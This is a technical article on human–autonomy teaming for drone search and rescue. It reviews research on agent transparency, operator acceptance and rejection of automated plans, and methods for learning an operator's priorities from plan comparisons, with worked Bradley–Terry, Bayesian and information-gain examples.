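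The layout should let a pilot compare plans quickly, but the success rate at the top could mislead. It combines the figures for objectives and risk, so it already includes a judgement about how much risk a better result is worth. Ernst and colleagues want to leave that judgement to the pilot, but a pilot who simply picks the plan with the higher success rate has accepted the judgement built into the figure. Earlier simulations with airline and drone pilots support the colour-coded icons, since participants accurately identified systems that were not in their normal state. But they were monitoring equipment, which is a different task from choosing between two flawed plans.

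### Three levels of transparency

The Air Force participants asked for reasons as well as results. Much of the research on what a system should show follows a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It applies the three steps of situation awareness (noticing, understanding and predicting) to what the operator needs to know about the system:

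| Level | What the system shows | Example from the search for the hikers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Two drones will search the valley and two will search the ridge |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The valley comes first because fog is due there at four |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The drones should cover 90 per cent of the area by dusk, but wind on the ridge could reduce this to 70 per cent |

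Each step of situation awareness depends on the one before, since people can't understand what they haven't noticed, but transparency doesn't have to build up this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, points out that nobody had tested this suggestion. In the experiments she reviews, each higher level of transparency typically includes the information from the levels below, so the experiments don't show whether predictions would help an operator who wasn't given the reasons.

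The second level matters most when the operator has information the planner lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a planner that applies three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. Unless the planner shows its reasons, the operator may never realise a better plan is available. The drones might be avoiding a wood because of a flight ban that the police lifted an hour ago. If the display gives the ban as the reason for the detour, the coordinator can tell the planner to ignore the ban.

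The difficulty at the third level is showing uncertainty in a form that people read correctly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks fivefold. People also take more risks when shown a chance of loss than when shown the equivalent chance of success. Chen and colleagues concede that the research on the best format is unclear, but they advise using ranges or graphics where possible, describing military plans by their chance of success, and training operators to read extreme values.

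Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the system's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones, so an experiment has to measure both. They do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. An operator who can see that a planner is unreliable should trust it less.

### Plan A or plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a simplified version of the IMPACT interface. For every mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

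Bhaskara reports that the lowest level showed participants only the basic plan, such as which boat would search which sector. The middle level added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed the agent's uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle icon became transparent, and a line of text described the uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed.

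Someone who accepted plan A every time, without reading anything, would be right in five missions out of eight (62.5 per cent) and have a perfect record of correct acceptances. The operator can improve on the agent only by rejecting plan A when it is wrong, so the rate of correct rejections measures what the operator contributes. That rate needs to be read alongside the rate of correct acceptances, because someone who always chose plan B would reject every wrong recommendation but be right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

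The table gives the results for both. The figures for the lowest level come from subtracting the improvements Bhaskara reports. The third row combines the first two, weighted by the number of missions that favoured each plan (five for plan A and three for plan B).

| Percentage of missions | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances, when plan A was better | about 76 | 87 | 89 |
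| Correct rejections, when plan B was better | about 55 | 67 | 81 |
| Right choice overall | about 68 | about 80 | 86 |
| Right choice if always accepting plan A | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

With only the basic plan, participants did little better than if they had accepted everything. They caught just over half of the agent's mistakes, but lost most of the benefit by rejecting about a quarter of its good plans. Adding reasons improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points but made no significant difference to correct acceptances. A statement that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain gives the operator something specific to check against the latest messages.

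Mercado and colleagues found that the extra information did not slow people down or increase their workload, measured either by ratings or objectively. People trusted the agent's decisions more at the highest level than at the lowest. One weakness is that each person faced only three wrong recommendations at each level, so the rates of correct rejection depend on few decisions per person.

The highest level also combined predictions with uncertainty, as the model does. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe. All participants saw the plan and the reasons, then the same display with predictions added, and then with uncertainty added as well. The predictions for each plan included time, fuel and sensor coverage. The uncertainty display showed what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead, for example that the vehicles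 would find a missing man quickly.

Showing uncertainty again improved performance, most clearly in correct rejections. This time it did not significantly raise trust, and the display with uncertainty received the lowest usability scores of the three. Bhaskara notes that the first report of this experiment gave too few statistics to show which differences in acceptances and usability were significant.

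### When operators agree too readily

A larger experiment had almost the opposite result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. A program recommended one of two vehicles as plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose plan B. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 75 per cent of the time.

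The right vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weights of these measures varied by mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's figures. With low transparency, students saw the weight the program gave each measure. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each measure, which conditions it had taken into account and how it had adjusted the figures.

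High transparency increased correct acceptances but did not change correct rejections. Overall, the students became better at telling good recommendations from bad, but also more inclined to agree with the program. They made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. Measuring only speed, workload and trust would not have shown that the students were no better at rejecting bad recommendations.

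The results may differ from Mercado's because the systems made different kinds of mistakes. Mercado's agent was wrong because of outside information that participants received in messages, and the display showed what the agent was unsure of. The program in the 2024 experiment was wrong because it overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. To notice this, a student had to compare the graph with the map and see, for example, that a symbol was missing. The high-transparency display contained evidence of the mistake, but it also made the recommendation look well worked out.

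Similar experiments, some by the same researchers, give reason to take this seriously. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier vehicle-management studies in which transparency also made people more inclined to agree, and a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, in which people correctly rejected advice less often with transparency. In work by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew beforehand how reliable the program was. Transparency helped them reject bad advice from the less reliable program but not from the more reliable one, possibly because they saw less need to check it.

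About half of the 131 students also saw how confident the program was in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant it was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. The labels did not help overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its bad recommendations but also more of its good ones, and they took longer. High transparency made these students better overall at telling good recommendations from bad, but it did not change how they reacted to low confidence.

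A confidence label is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is usually wrong. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, the system was right only 25 per cent of the time when it reported low confidence, so pilots who rejected all such advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time. If the students had rejected the program's advice whenever it was somewhat confident, they would have been right in only 40 per cent of those missions.

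### Complacency and ambiguous information

In this research, complacency means accepting an agent's recommendations without checking them properly. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied it in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, using a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Participants guided the convoy, watched for threats and answered messages from their commanders while an agent suggested route changes.

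One group learned only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received the report, for example one hour. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted or thickened since then.

In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. Those who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason. The group that also saw the age of the report accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the group with the reason alone, and not significantly fewer than the group with no reason. Neither response times nor overall workload ratings differed between the groups, so Bhaskara's suggestion that the extra information overwhelmed people is only one possibility. Participants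 may instead have given up on an ambiguous clue and gone along with the agent.

The group that saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but it trusted the agent significantly less than the group that also saw the report's age, and it rated the system less usable than both other groups did. A designer who chose a display by these ratings would have picked one that made operators more complacent.

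In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals appeared to matter more. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from unclear explanations. A coordinator may therefore benefit more from seeing both search plans with the same facts about each than from reading a longer explanation of the recommended one.

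More transparency is better only for some kinds of information. Showing operators an agent's reasons has helped fairly consistently, at least with accepting good plans. Showing its predictions has had mixed results. In a simulation with a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, people understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its next state better when they could see its predictions. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. But in an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, people who saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw only the agent's reasons.

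The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* finds that transparency tends to help people respond to an agent's proposals without adding to their workload, though results vary between tasks. Helldin and colleagues, however, found that showing people a target classifier's uncertainty made them more accurate but slower, and increased their workload.

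### A display that suits the task

The right amount of detail can depend heavily on the task, as a recent experiment with a robot arm shows. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot while software guesses the person's goal and adds its own steering. If the software guesses wrong, the person has to pull the arm back. The 25 participants had to judge whether the robot's guess was right, though they were not choosing between finished plans.

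The sparse visual display drew a box around the object the robot predicted the person wanted. The rich one drew boxes around every possible object, with names and confidence scores, in colours from red to green. Two spoken versions gave similar information through headphones. Participants also worked with the robot without any display and steered it entirely by themselves. They put bottles and condiments on shelves in one task and sorted recycling from a cluttered table in the other.

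With each of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no feedback. None was significantly better than the others on either measure. People could steer well knowing only the robot's best guess, and seeing its probabilities for the alternatives brought no measurable improvement.

Preferences, on the other hand, changed with the task:

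| Favourite arrangement, percentage of 25 people | Shelving | Sorting recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual display | 52 | 16 |
| Sparse visual display | 24 | 48 |
| Spoken feedback, sparse or rich | 12 | 24 |
| No feedback or no assistance | 12 | 12 |

Participants liked the confidence scores when there was little else to look at. On the cluttered table, one participant "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Sorting was also the only task in which any display significantly increased trust compared with no feedback, and only the sparse display did so.

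The change in preferences counts against using one level of detail for every situation, although the two tasks differed in more than clutter and a preference doesn't show that people perform better. Belsare and colleagues propose displays that adapt to the task and the user, but have not tested them yet. A simpler option is to let the operator switch views. Nine of the twelve participants in the Air Force experiment said they preferred being able to change how many plans they saw.

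## Working out priorities from comparisons

When the coordinator picks plan B over plan A, the software learns which plan the coordinator prefers but not why. To find the likely reason, it calculates how likely that choice would be under each set of weights the coordinator might have. Then it assigns more probability to the weights that made the choice likely.

### From scores to a probability

A choice between two plans depends only on the difference between their scores. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) writes this difference as the weights multiplied by the differences in features. Plan A covers 0.4 more ground than plan B and keeps 0.5 less battery in reserve, so:

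score of A − score of B = (0.4 × weight on coverage) − (0.5 × weight on reserve)

If the coordinator never made mistakes, picking B would prove that this difference is negative. If the weights add up to 1, the software could then rule out every coverage weight above about 0.56. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, call this a cut because it removes part of the range of possible weights. But a tired coordinator can press the wrong button, and a single wrong cut would permanently remove the true weights.

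The Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice model for two options, allows for mistakes:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and rises towards 100 per cent as A's lead in score grows. The consistency parameter β sets how fast it rises. At β = 0 the coordinator chooses at random, and at a very high β almost always picks the higher-scoring plan. With β at 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring plan, and a lead of 0.5 gives 92 per cent.

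Some researchers replace the Bradley–Terry curve with the normal distribution's curve, which assumes that people perceive each score with a random error. The two curves are similar, but Bradley–Terry assigns a higher probability to large mistakes. Bıyık preferred the Bradley–Terry curve for a walking exoskeleton because it performed better.

Suppose the software considers only three sets of weights for the coordinator:

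| Weights (coverage, reserve) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

### Updating beliefs about the weights

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For each set of weights, the software multiplies its old belief by the probability of the operator's answer given those weights. It then divides the results by their total so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

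The software starts by giving each of the three sets a probability of one third. When the coordinator picks B, the products are 0.083, 0.187 and 0.277. Their total is 0.548, so the new probabilities are about 0.15, 0.34 and 0.51. On these figures, the coordinator probably cares most about battery reserve, but the opposite is still possible. If the software showed the same pair again, the predicted probability of the coordinator picking A would be 35 per cent, down from 45 per cent before the answer.

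A second answer can shift the beliefs back toward coverage. Suppose plan C covers 0.7 of the ground with a reserve of 0.6, plan D covers 0.4 with a reserve of 0.9, and the coordinator picks C. The beliefs become about 0.25, 0.40 and 0.34, so the balanced weights are now the most likely. The coordinator gave up 0.4 of coverage for 0.5 more reserve in the first choice, but did not give up 0.3 of coverage for 0.3 more reserve in the second. Someone who gave both answers without error would value coverage between 1 and 1.25 times as much as reserve.

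Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the plans on the screen. The order of the questions then makes no difference. The assumption fails if, for example, the coordinator picks a cautious plan to make up for having just picked a bold one.

Real systems consider far more than three sets of weights. With many features, the software can't check every combination, so it draws a sample. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves randomly through the possible weights and visits those with higher belief more often. A few thousand draws can approximate the full set of beliefs.

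The starting beliefs need not be equal either. If the operator can demonstrate the task, Bıyık uses the demonstration to set them, favouring weights under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well. Comparisons then refine these beliefs. Bıyık argues that this order is the most efficient, since the software can focus its questions on what the demonstration left unclear. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning from comparisons, also accepts demonstrations as a starting point. Someone must supply the features, so the library learns only the weights.

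### Other kinds of answer

The update works the same way for any form of feedback, as long as there is a formula for the probability of each possible answer. When the operator picks the best of several plans, the usual formula is:

probability of choosing a plan = exp(β × its score) / (sum of exp(β × score) over all the plans shown)

With two plans, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the coordinator starts afresh, sees plans A, B and C together and picks C. Because plan C is a compromise, the three sets of weights give it almost the same chance of being picked (31, 36 and 31 per cent). The probability the software gives each set therefore stays close to one third, even though it showed three plans.

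A ranking would have given the software more information. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the operator picks the best plan, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the coordinator ranks C first, B second and A last, the software multiplies the probability of choosing C from all three by the probability of choosing B over A. The beliefs become 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48. Nearly all the change comes from the order of the two rejected plans.

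These formulas go wrong when two of the plans are nearly identical. A coordinator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a 75 per cent chance of choosing A over B. If the planner adds a copy of A with one route moved fifty metres, the formula gives an 86 per cent chance of choosing one of the two copies, although the coordinator still faces the same decision. If the coordinator then picks B, the software will underestimate how likely that choice was and adjust its estimate of the coordinator's priorities too far. A planner that shows distinct alternatives avoids this error and also saves the operator time.

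For scaled comparisons, the software calculates where an operator who made no errors would put the slider. Bıyık's model then adds a random error from a normal distribution and rounds to the nearest position the slider allows. A slider with only three positions gives the choices "A", "about equal" and "B", so the same model covers both forms of feedback.

The table compares the beliefs after different answers about plans A and B. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the best and worst possible plans differ by 0.4 under each set of weights and that the coordinator would use the slider's full range. The typical error is 0.35, the figure for real people in the drink-serving experiments.

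| Answer about A and B | Belief in 0.8, 0.2 | Belief in 0.5, 0.5 | Belief in 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "B", with no other option than "A" | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| "About equal" | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Slider a tenth of the way towards B | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

A coordinator with balanced weights would slightly prefer B. The forced choice doesn't record how slight the preference is, so the software assigns most of the probability to a coordinator who cares mainly about reserve. The slider shows that the preference is slight, which is evidence for balanced weights. This advantage would shrink if people typically placed the slider less accurately.

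### When a weighted sum is too simple

A weighted sum can't express a preference for the middle of a range. If flying height is a feature, a positive weight favours the greatest height allowed and a negative one favours the lowest. The coordinator probably wants the drones low enough to spot a person and high enough to clear the trees.

Designers can often solve this with a better feature, such as the distance from a height of 60 metres. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith do something similar for a fleet of robots that monitors the environment. Scientists may disagree about which regions matter most, and a second visit to a region is usually worth less than the first. In their objective, each repeat visit counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, so if the fraction is one half, three visits are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25.

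The user's fraction is unknown, so the software includes a separate feature for each of several possible fractions and learns a weight for each feature from the user's choices between sets of tours. The objective is still a weighted sum, but it can represent diminishing returns. The rescue software could treat battery reserve the same way, to reflect that the last few minutes of flight matter most. The drawback is that there are more weights to learn.

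*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which keeps a range of possible scores for every plan and treats plans with similar features as having similar scores. When the operator prefers one plan, the software raises its estimate for that plan and for others like it. Its estimates stay uncertain for plans unlike any it has shown, and the software uses that uncertainty to help choose the next comparison.

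Bıyık tested the method on a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Participants gave eight targets different values from 2 to 9, then taught the robot by comparing shots. Under a weighted sum, the best shot always lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach, wherever the participant's favourite target was. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted participants' answers significantly better than the weighted sum did, and participants rated the resulting robot more highly. The task suited the method because the targets' positions gave no reason to use a weighted sum. For objectives that are close to a weighted sum, the Gaussian process's extra flexibility may bring little benefit.

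A Gaussian process still needs a short list of features, but a neural network can work from a fuller description of a plan, such as the coordinates of every route or the frames of a video. It calculates a score using many adjustable numbers called parameters. For robot movements, it can score each moment separately and add up the results.

The network learns from a record of past comparisons. For each pair, it scores both plans, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability for each answer. The training program then calculates the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the operator's actual answer:

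loss = −log(probability the network gave to the operator's answer)

Here log is the natural logarithm. If the network assigned A a probability of 0.75, the loss is 0.29 if the operator picked A and 1.39 if the operator picked B. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which tends to raise the score of the plan the operator preferred and lower the score of the other. The adjustment is stronger when the network assigned the operator's choice a lower probability. After many passes through the record, the network should also score new plans in line with the operator's preferences.

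The network can learn features that no designer listed, provided that its input contains them. But ordinary training produces one set of parameters, with no measure of how many other sets would explain the answers equally well. Bıyık prefers simpler objectives partly because updating beliefs about every parameter of a large network is impractical. With only a few dozen answers, a network may also fit coincidences in the data, such as a preference for plans that happened to appear on sunny days.

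A model can also learn to predict which of two behaviours an operator will prefer. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) takes this approach because expert operators may be unable to give their exact reasons for a preference. It trains the model on pairs of behaviours, so the operator doesn't have to name features or weights. It then uses the model to build the objective of a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

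### What comparisons cannot settle

More answers usually make the software more certain, but some questions about the operator's priorities remain open however many answers it collects.

Choices alone don't reveal the scale of the objective. The choice model multiplies β by the difference in scores, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with a β of 5 predict the same answers as weights of 1.6 and 0.4 with a β of 2.5. The software therefore can't distinguish an operator who cares a great deal but answers carelessly from one who cares less but answers carefully. Adding the same amount to every plan's score doesn't change the predicted choices either.

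Designers get round this by fixing the scale themselves, usually by making the weights add up to 1 or by choosing a value for β, though a badly chosen β causes other problems. The scale matters if the software adds the learned score to another score or compares how strongly two operators feel. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019) gives the scale a practical meaning by measuring weights in time. Each weight is the amount of time a robot would have to save before the user would let it break a particular traffic rule.

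Features that always vary together cause a different difficulty. Suppose that every plan that saves ten minutes also saves the same share of battery. The software can then learn only how much the coordinator values the two together. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on time and battery would predict the same answers as weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so more answers would not help the software choose between them. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) found a partial overlap of this kind in a simulated medication-delivery task, where the quickest routes often used less battery too.

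The ambiguity is harmless as long as the quickest route also uses the least battery, but a headwind might make the quickest route use the most. The software would then have to choose between saving time and saving battery with no evidence about which the coordinator values more. It could get that evidence beforehand by asking the coordinator to compare a faster plan with one that uses less battery, if the terrain and weather allow such a pair.

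Some uncertainty about the weights can be left unresolved because, as *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* shows, different weights can lead to the same robot behaviour. If A and B were the only possible plans, every weight on coverage above 0.56 would lead to plan A, so finding out whether the true figure was 0.6 or 0.9 would waste the coordinator's time.

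A missing feature is more dangerous, because the software can become confident in the wrong priorities. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with 500 simulated people, who each taught a robot arm by giving one demonstration and then answering ten comparisons. The task depended on three features. When the robot's model included only two, the robot performed worse as it received more answers, because it treated choices based on the missing feature as evidence about the other two. Similarly, each choice of a plan that passes over the hut could make the rescue software more confident that the coordinator cares about coverage.

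One remedy is to let the operator add features. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes an interface that does this for drones in wilderness rescue. Its test scenario, a search for an overdue backpacker in the Colorado mountains, shows why a fixed list is not enough. After a night of snow and high winds, the missing man may have sheltered somewhere protected from the west, and another team is already covering the northern valley. The operator can sketch a new area on the map, relate it to a search instruction such as "north of the neighbourhood", mark places to visit or avoid, and say which features have priority. The software combines these inputs with existing map data, such as trails and tree cover, to estimate how valuable each location is to the search.

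Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried the interface. It matched their priorities at least as well as a method that infers an objective from behaviour, and needed far less input and computing time. The operators drew and stated their priorities rather than comparing plans, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well comparisons would have worked. But an operator could combine the two approaches by naming a new feature and then making a few comparisons to set its weight.

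### Learning an operator's preferences for a mission

In *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, Somers and Hollinger taught planning software to weigh the goals of underwater survey missions. A scientist planning a route for an underwater robot has to balance the value of the data against risks such as collisions with ships. The software proposes a route, the expert corrects it, for example by moving one of its points, and the software learns from the difference between the two routes.

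The basic version changes the weights directly, without calculating probabilities:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of the improved route − features of the proposed route)

In the rescue, suppose the weights on coverage and reserve are both 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The coordinator changes a plan so that coverage falls by 0.1 and reserve rises by 0.2. The new weights are 0.4 and 0.7, and the planner will save more battery next time.

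This rule is quick but reacts just as strongly to a careless correction as to a careful one. Somers and Hollinger therefore kept the weights from all earlier corrections, fitted a normal distribution to the values for each feature and used its mean as the new estimate. When there were only a few corrections, they used the median instead. This gave a single bad correction much less influence.

Somers and Hollinger first tested both versions of the software in simulation. The person improving the routes saw a map that combined risk and information using known weights of −10 and 30, so the researchers could check whether the software recovered them. Each version went through 20 trials of 16 corrections. The version with a memory accumulated error more slowly and settled smoothly towards the right ratio, while a single poor correction could still push the basic version away from it. Somers and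 Hollinger report that 10 to 15 corrections are enough for reliable learning. But the person did not have to weigh risk against information, because the map already combined them. The test therefore shows that the software can recover a known trade-off, which is easier than learning one that a person has never put into numbers.

The field trials took place in an inlet of Puddingstone Reservoir in California. Somers and Hollinger taught the software their own preferences about water depth and temperature, surveyed the inlet to map both, and sent an autonomous vehicle along the routes it planned. They then compared the ratio of depth to temperature along these routes with the ratio along routes a person had planned for the same purpose.

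| Mission | Learned ratio of weights | Ratio along the software's route | Ratio along the person's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, cool water | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.45 |
| Close to 6 metres deep and 27°C | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

The figures for deep, cool water omit the minus signs, which the paper prints inconsistently. For comparison, a standard back-and-forth survey pattern had a ratio of 1.16 and was much longer. In a third mission, the software learned to weight a depth of 6 metres almost ten times as heavily as a particular temperature, and its route followed the 6-metre contour closely.

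The close match between the two routes is the more useful result. The learned weights don't have to match the ratio along a route, since a planner that weights depth 2.5 times as heavily as temperature will not necessarily find a route with that ratio. Somers and Hollinger point out that deeper water is often colder, which limits the ratios any route can achieve. This link also means that two people with rather different priorities might have chosen similar routes, so the match is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems. Somers and Hollinger had not yet tested the method on a range of experts.

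*Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy*, a thesis on the same kind of lake mission, adds a method that requires less work from the operator. The software asks the operator to rank several plans or rate one, then combines the answers using a Gaussian process. This method also learned preferences accurately in simulated missions, but the field trial tested only the method based on corrections.

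Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues studied people teaching a robot their preferences for how it should move materials around an industrial site. Participants first drew traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Few people can foresee how much such rules will slow a robot down. The software therefore showed participants two routes at a time, some of which broke a rule to save time, and learned from their choices how much each rule mattered. It kept the route each participant had preferred so far as a candidate, so the robot always had an approved route.

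Nearly all the participants accepted some routes that broke their original rules. Within 20 choices, the robot's performance improved by 14 per cent on average, and the people whose rules had slowed it most gained the most. Participants' rules also became more alike. The 14 per cent figure reflects faster journeys, not how accurately the software learned each person's weights. The results show that people's first instructions can misstate what they want, and that people will revise them when they see how much each rule slows the robot.

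## Deciding what to ask and when to interrupt

Each answer gives the planning software only a little information about the coordinator's weights, so it matters which plans the software shows. If it pairs plans at random, some pairs will contain one plan that is better on both features, which makes the answer obvious. In others, the plans will be so alike that the coordinator's choice is little better than a guess. Either way, the coordinator spends time studying two plans and the software learns almost nothing.

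To avoid this, the software can use active querying. Before it shows a pair, it calculates how each possible answer would change its estimate of the operator's preferences, and it picks the pair whose answer is likely to be most useful. It usually looks only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions would take far too much computing. Researchers mainly use two measures of how useful a pair is likely to be.

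### Removing candidate weights

One measure is volume removal, the amount of belief that an answer is expected to rule out. When the coordinator picked plan B over plan A, the Bayesian update left beliefs that added up to 0.548 before the software rescaled them, so the answer had removed 0.452. If the coordinator had picked A, it would have removed 0.548. The software can calculate the average before it asks:

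expected removal = sum over the answers of (probability of the answer × (1 − probability of the answer))

Here the probability of each answer is an average over all the weights the software still considers possible. For plans A and B, the expected removal is 0.495. The maximum with two plans is 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. The method therefore looks for questions whose answers the software can't predict.

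But an answer can also be unpredictable because the coordinator has no reason to prefer either plan. Suppose plan E covers 0.70 of the ground with a battery reserve of 0.55, and plan F covers 0.72 with a reserve of 0.53. Under each of the three sets of weights, the coordinator has a 48 to 52 per cent chance of choosing E. The expected removal is 0.5, so the software would ask about E and F rather than A and B.

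In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, volume removal splits the range in half, so the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. They also prove that showing the same plan twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The method works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on some other pair, which may be more useful.

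### Maximising the expected information

The other measure is the information the software expects to gain about the weights. It uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If one answer has probability p and the other 1 − p, then:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information from a question is a difference between two entropies:

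expected information = entropy of the answer given the software's current beliefs − average entropy of the answer if the weights were known

The first term is high when the software can't predict the answer. The second is high when the coordinator would hesitate even with settled priorities. Subtracting the second from the first makes the software favour questions that it can't answer but the coordinator can, so this measure tends to produce easier questions.

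For plans A and B, the software gives A a 45 per cent chance of being preferred, so the first term is 0.993 bits. If the weights were known, that chance would be 75, 44 or 17 per cent, depending on the weights, and the second term, the average entropy, is 0.818 bits. The expected information gain from the question is therefore about 0.18 bits. For plans E and F, the first term is 1 bit, but the second is almost as large, so the expected gain is only about 0.0004 bits. It would take about 400 such questions to match the expected gain from comparing A and B.

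The table adds two more pairs, with the same three sets of weights and a β of 5:

| Pair (ground covered, battery reserve) | Chance of the first plan | Expected removal | Expected information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.30) or B (0.50, 0.80) | 45% | 0.495 | 0.18 |
| E (0.70, 0.55) or F (0.72, 0.53) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.0004 |
| A (0.90, 0.30) or a plan worse on both features (0.50, 0.20) | 77% | 0.353 | 0.02 |
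| An extreme pair: (0.95, 0.10) or (0.20, 0.95) | 47% | 0.498 | 0.39 |

Both measures give a low value to the pair in which A is better on both features. Only the information measure also gives a low value to the pair E and F, which would be a waste of time to ask about.

The system learns twice as much from asking about the extreme pair as from asking about A and B, but a coordinator who needs a plan for tonight has little use for one that searches a fifth of the ground. The best question for learning may therefore do little to help the coordinator choose a plan now. The choice model also assumes that a bigger difference in score always makes a choice easier, but people may struggle to compare plans that have little in common. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the ideal query as a balance between similarity and distinctness.

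### What the experiments had shown by 2022

Bıyık compared two measures for choosing questions, volume removal and expected information, on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users. Choosing by expected information led to faster learning on all four tasks. Adding an "about equal" button helped volume removal considerably, partly because a pair of identical plans no longer got the best score, but expected information still did better.

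Fifteen people taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 taught a real robot arm to reach for a target. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They rated the questions chosen for information significantly easier to answer in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also found significantly fewer pairs impossible to tell apart and preferred the resulting behaviour.

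The information measure's questions were easier than volume removal's, but the simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on them than on random pairs. Random pairs are often easy, as when one plan is plainly better, but the software learns little from such easy questions. With the information measure, the questions are about as easy and the software learns faster.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing the best question at each step would come close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık withdrew that guarantee in the 2022 thesis because it requires a mathematical property that expected information lacks when each question depends on earlier answers.

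Starting with a demonstration can save more questions than using a better measure to choose them. In simulations that chose questions by volume removal, one good demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the software as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hard to give, the software learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one.

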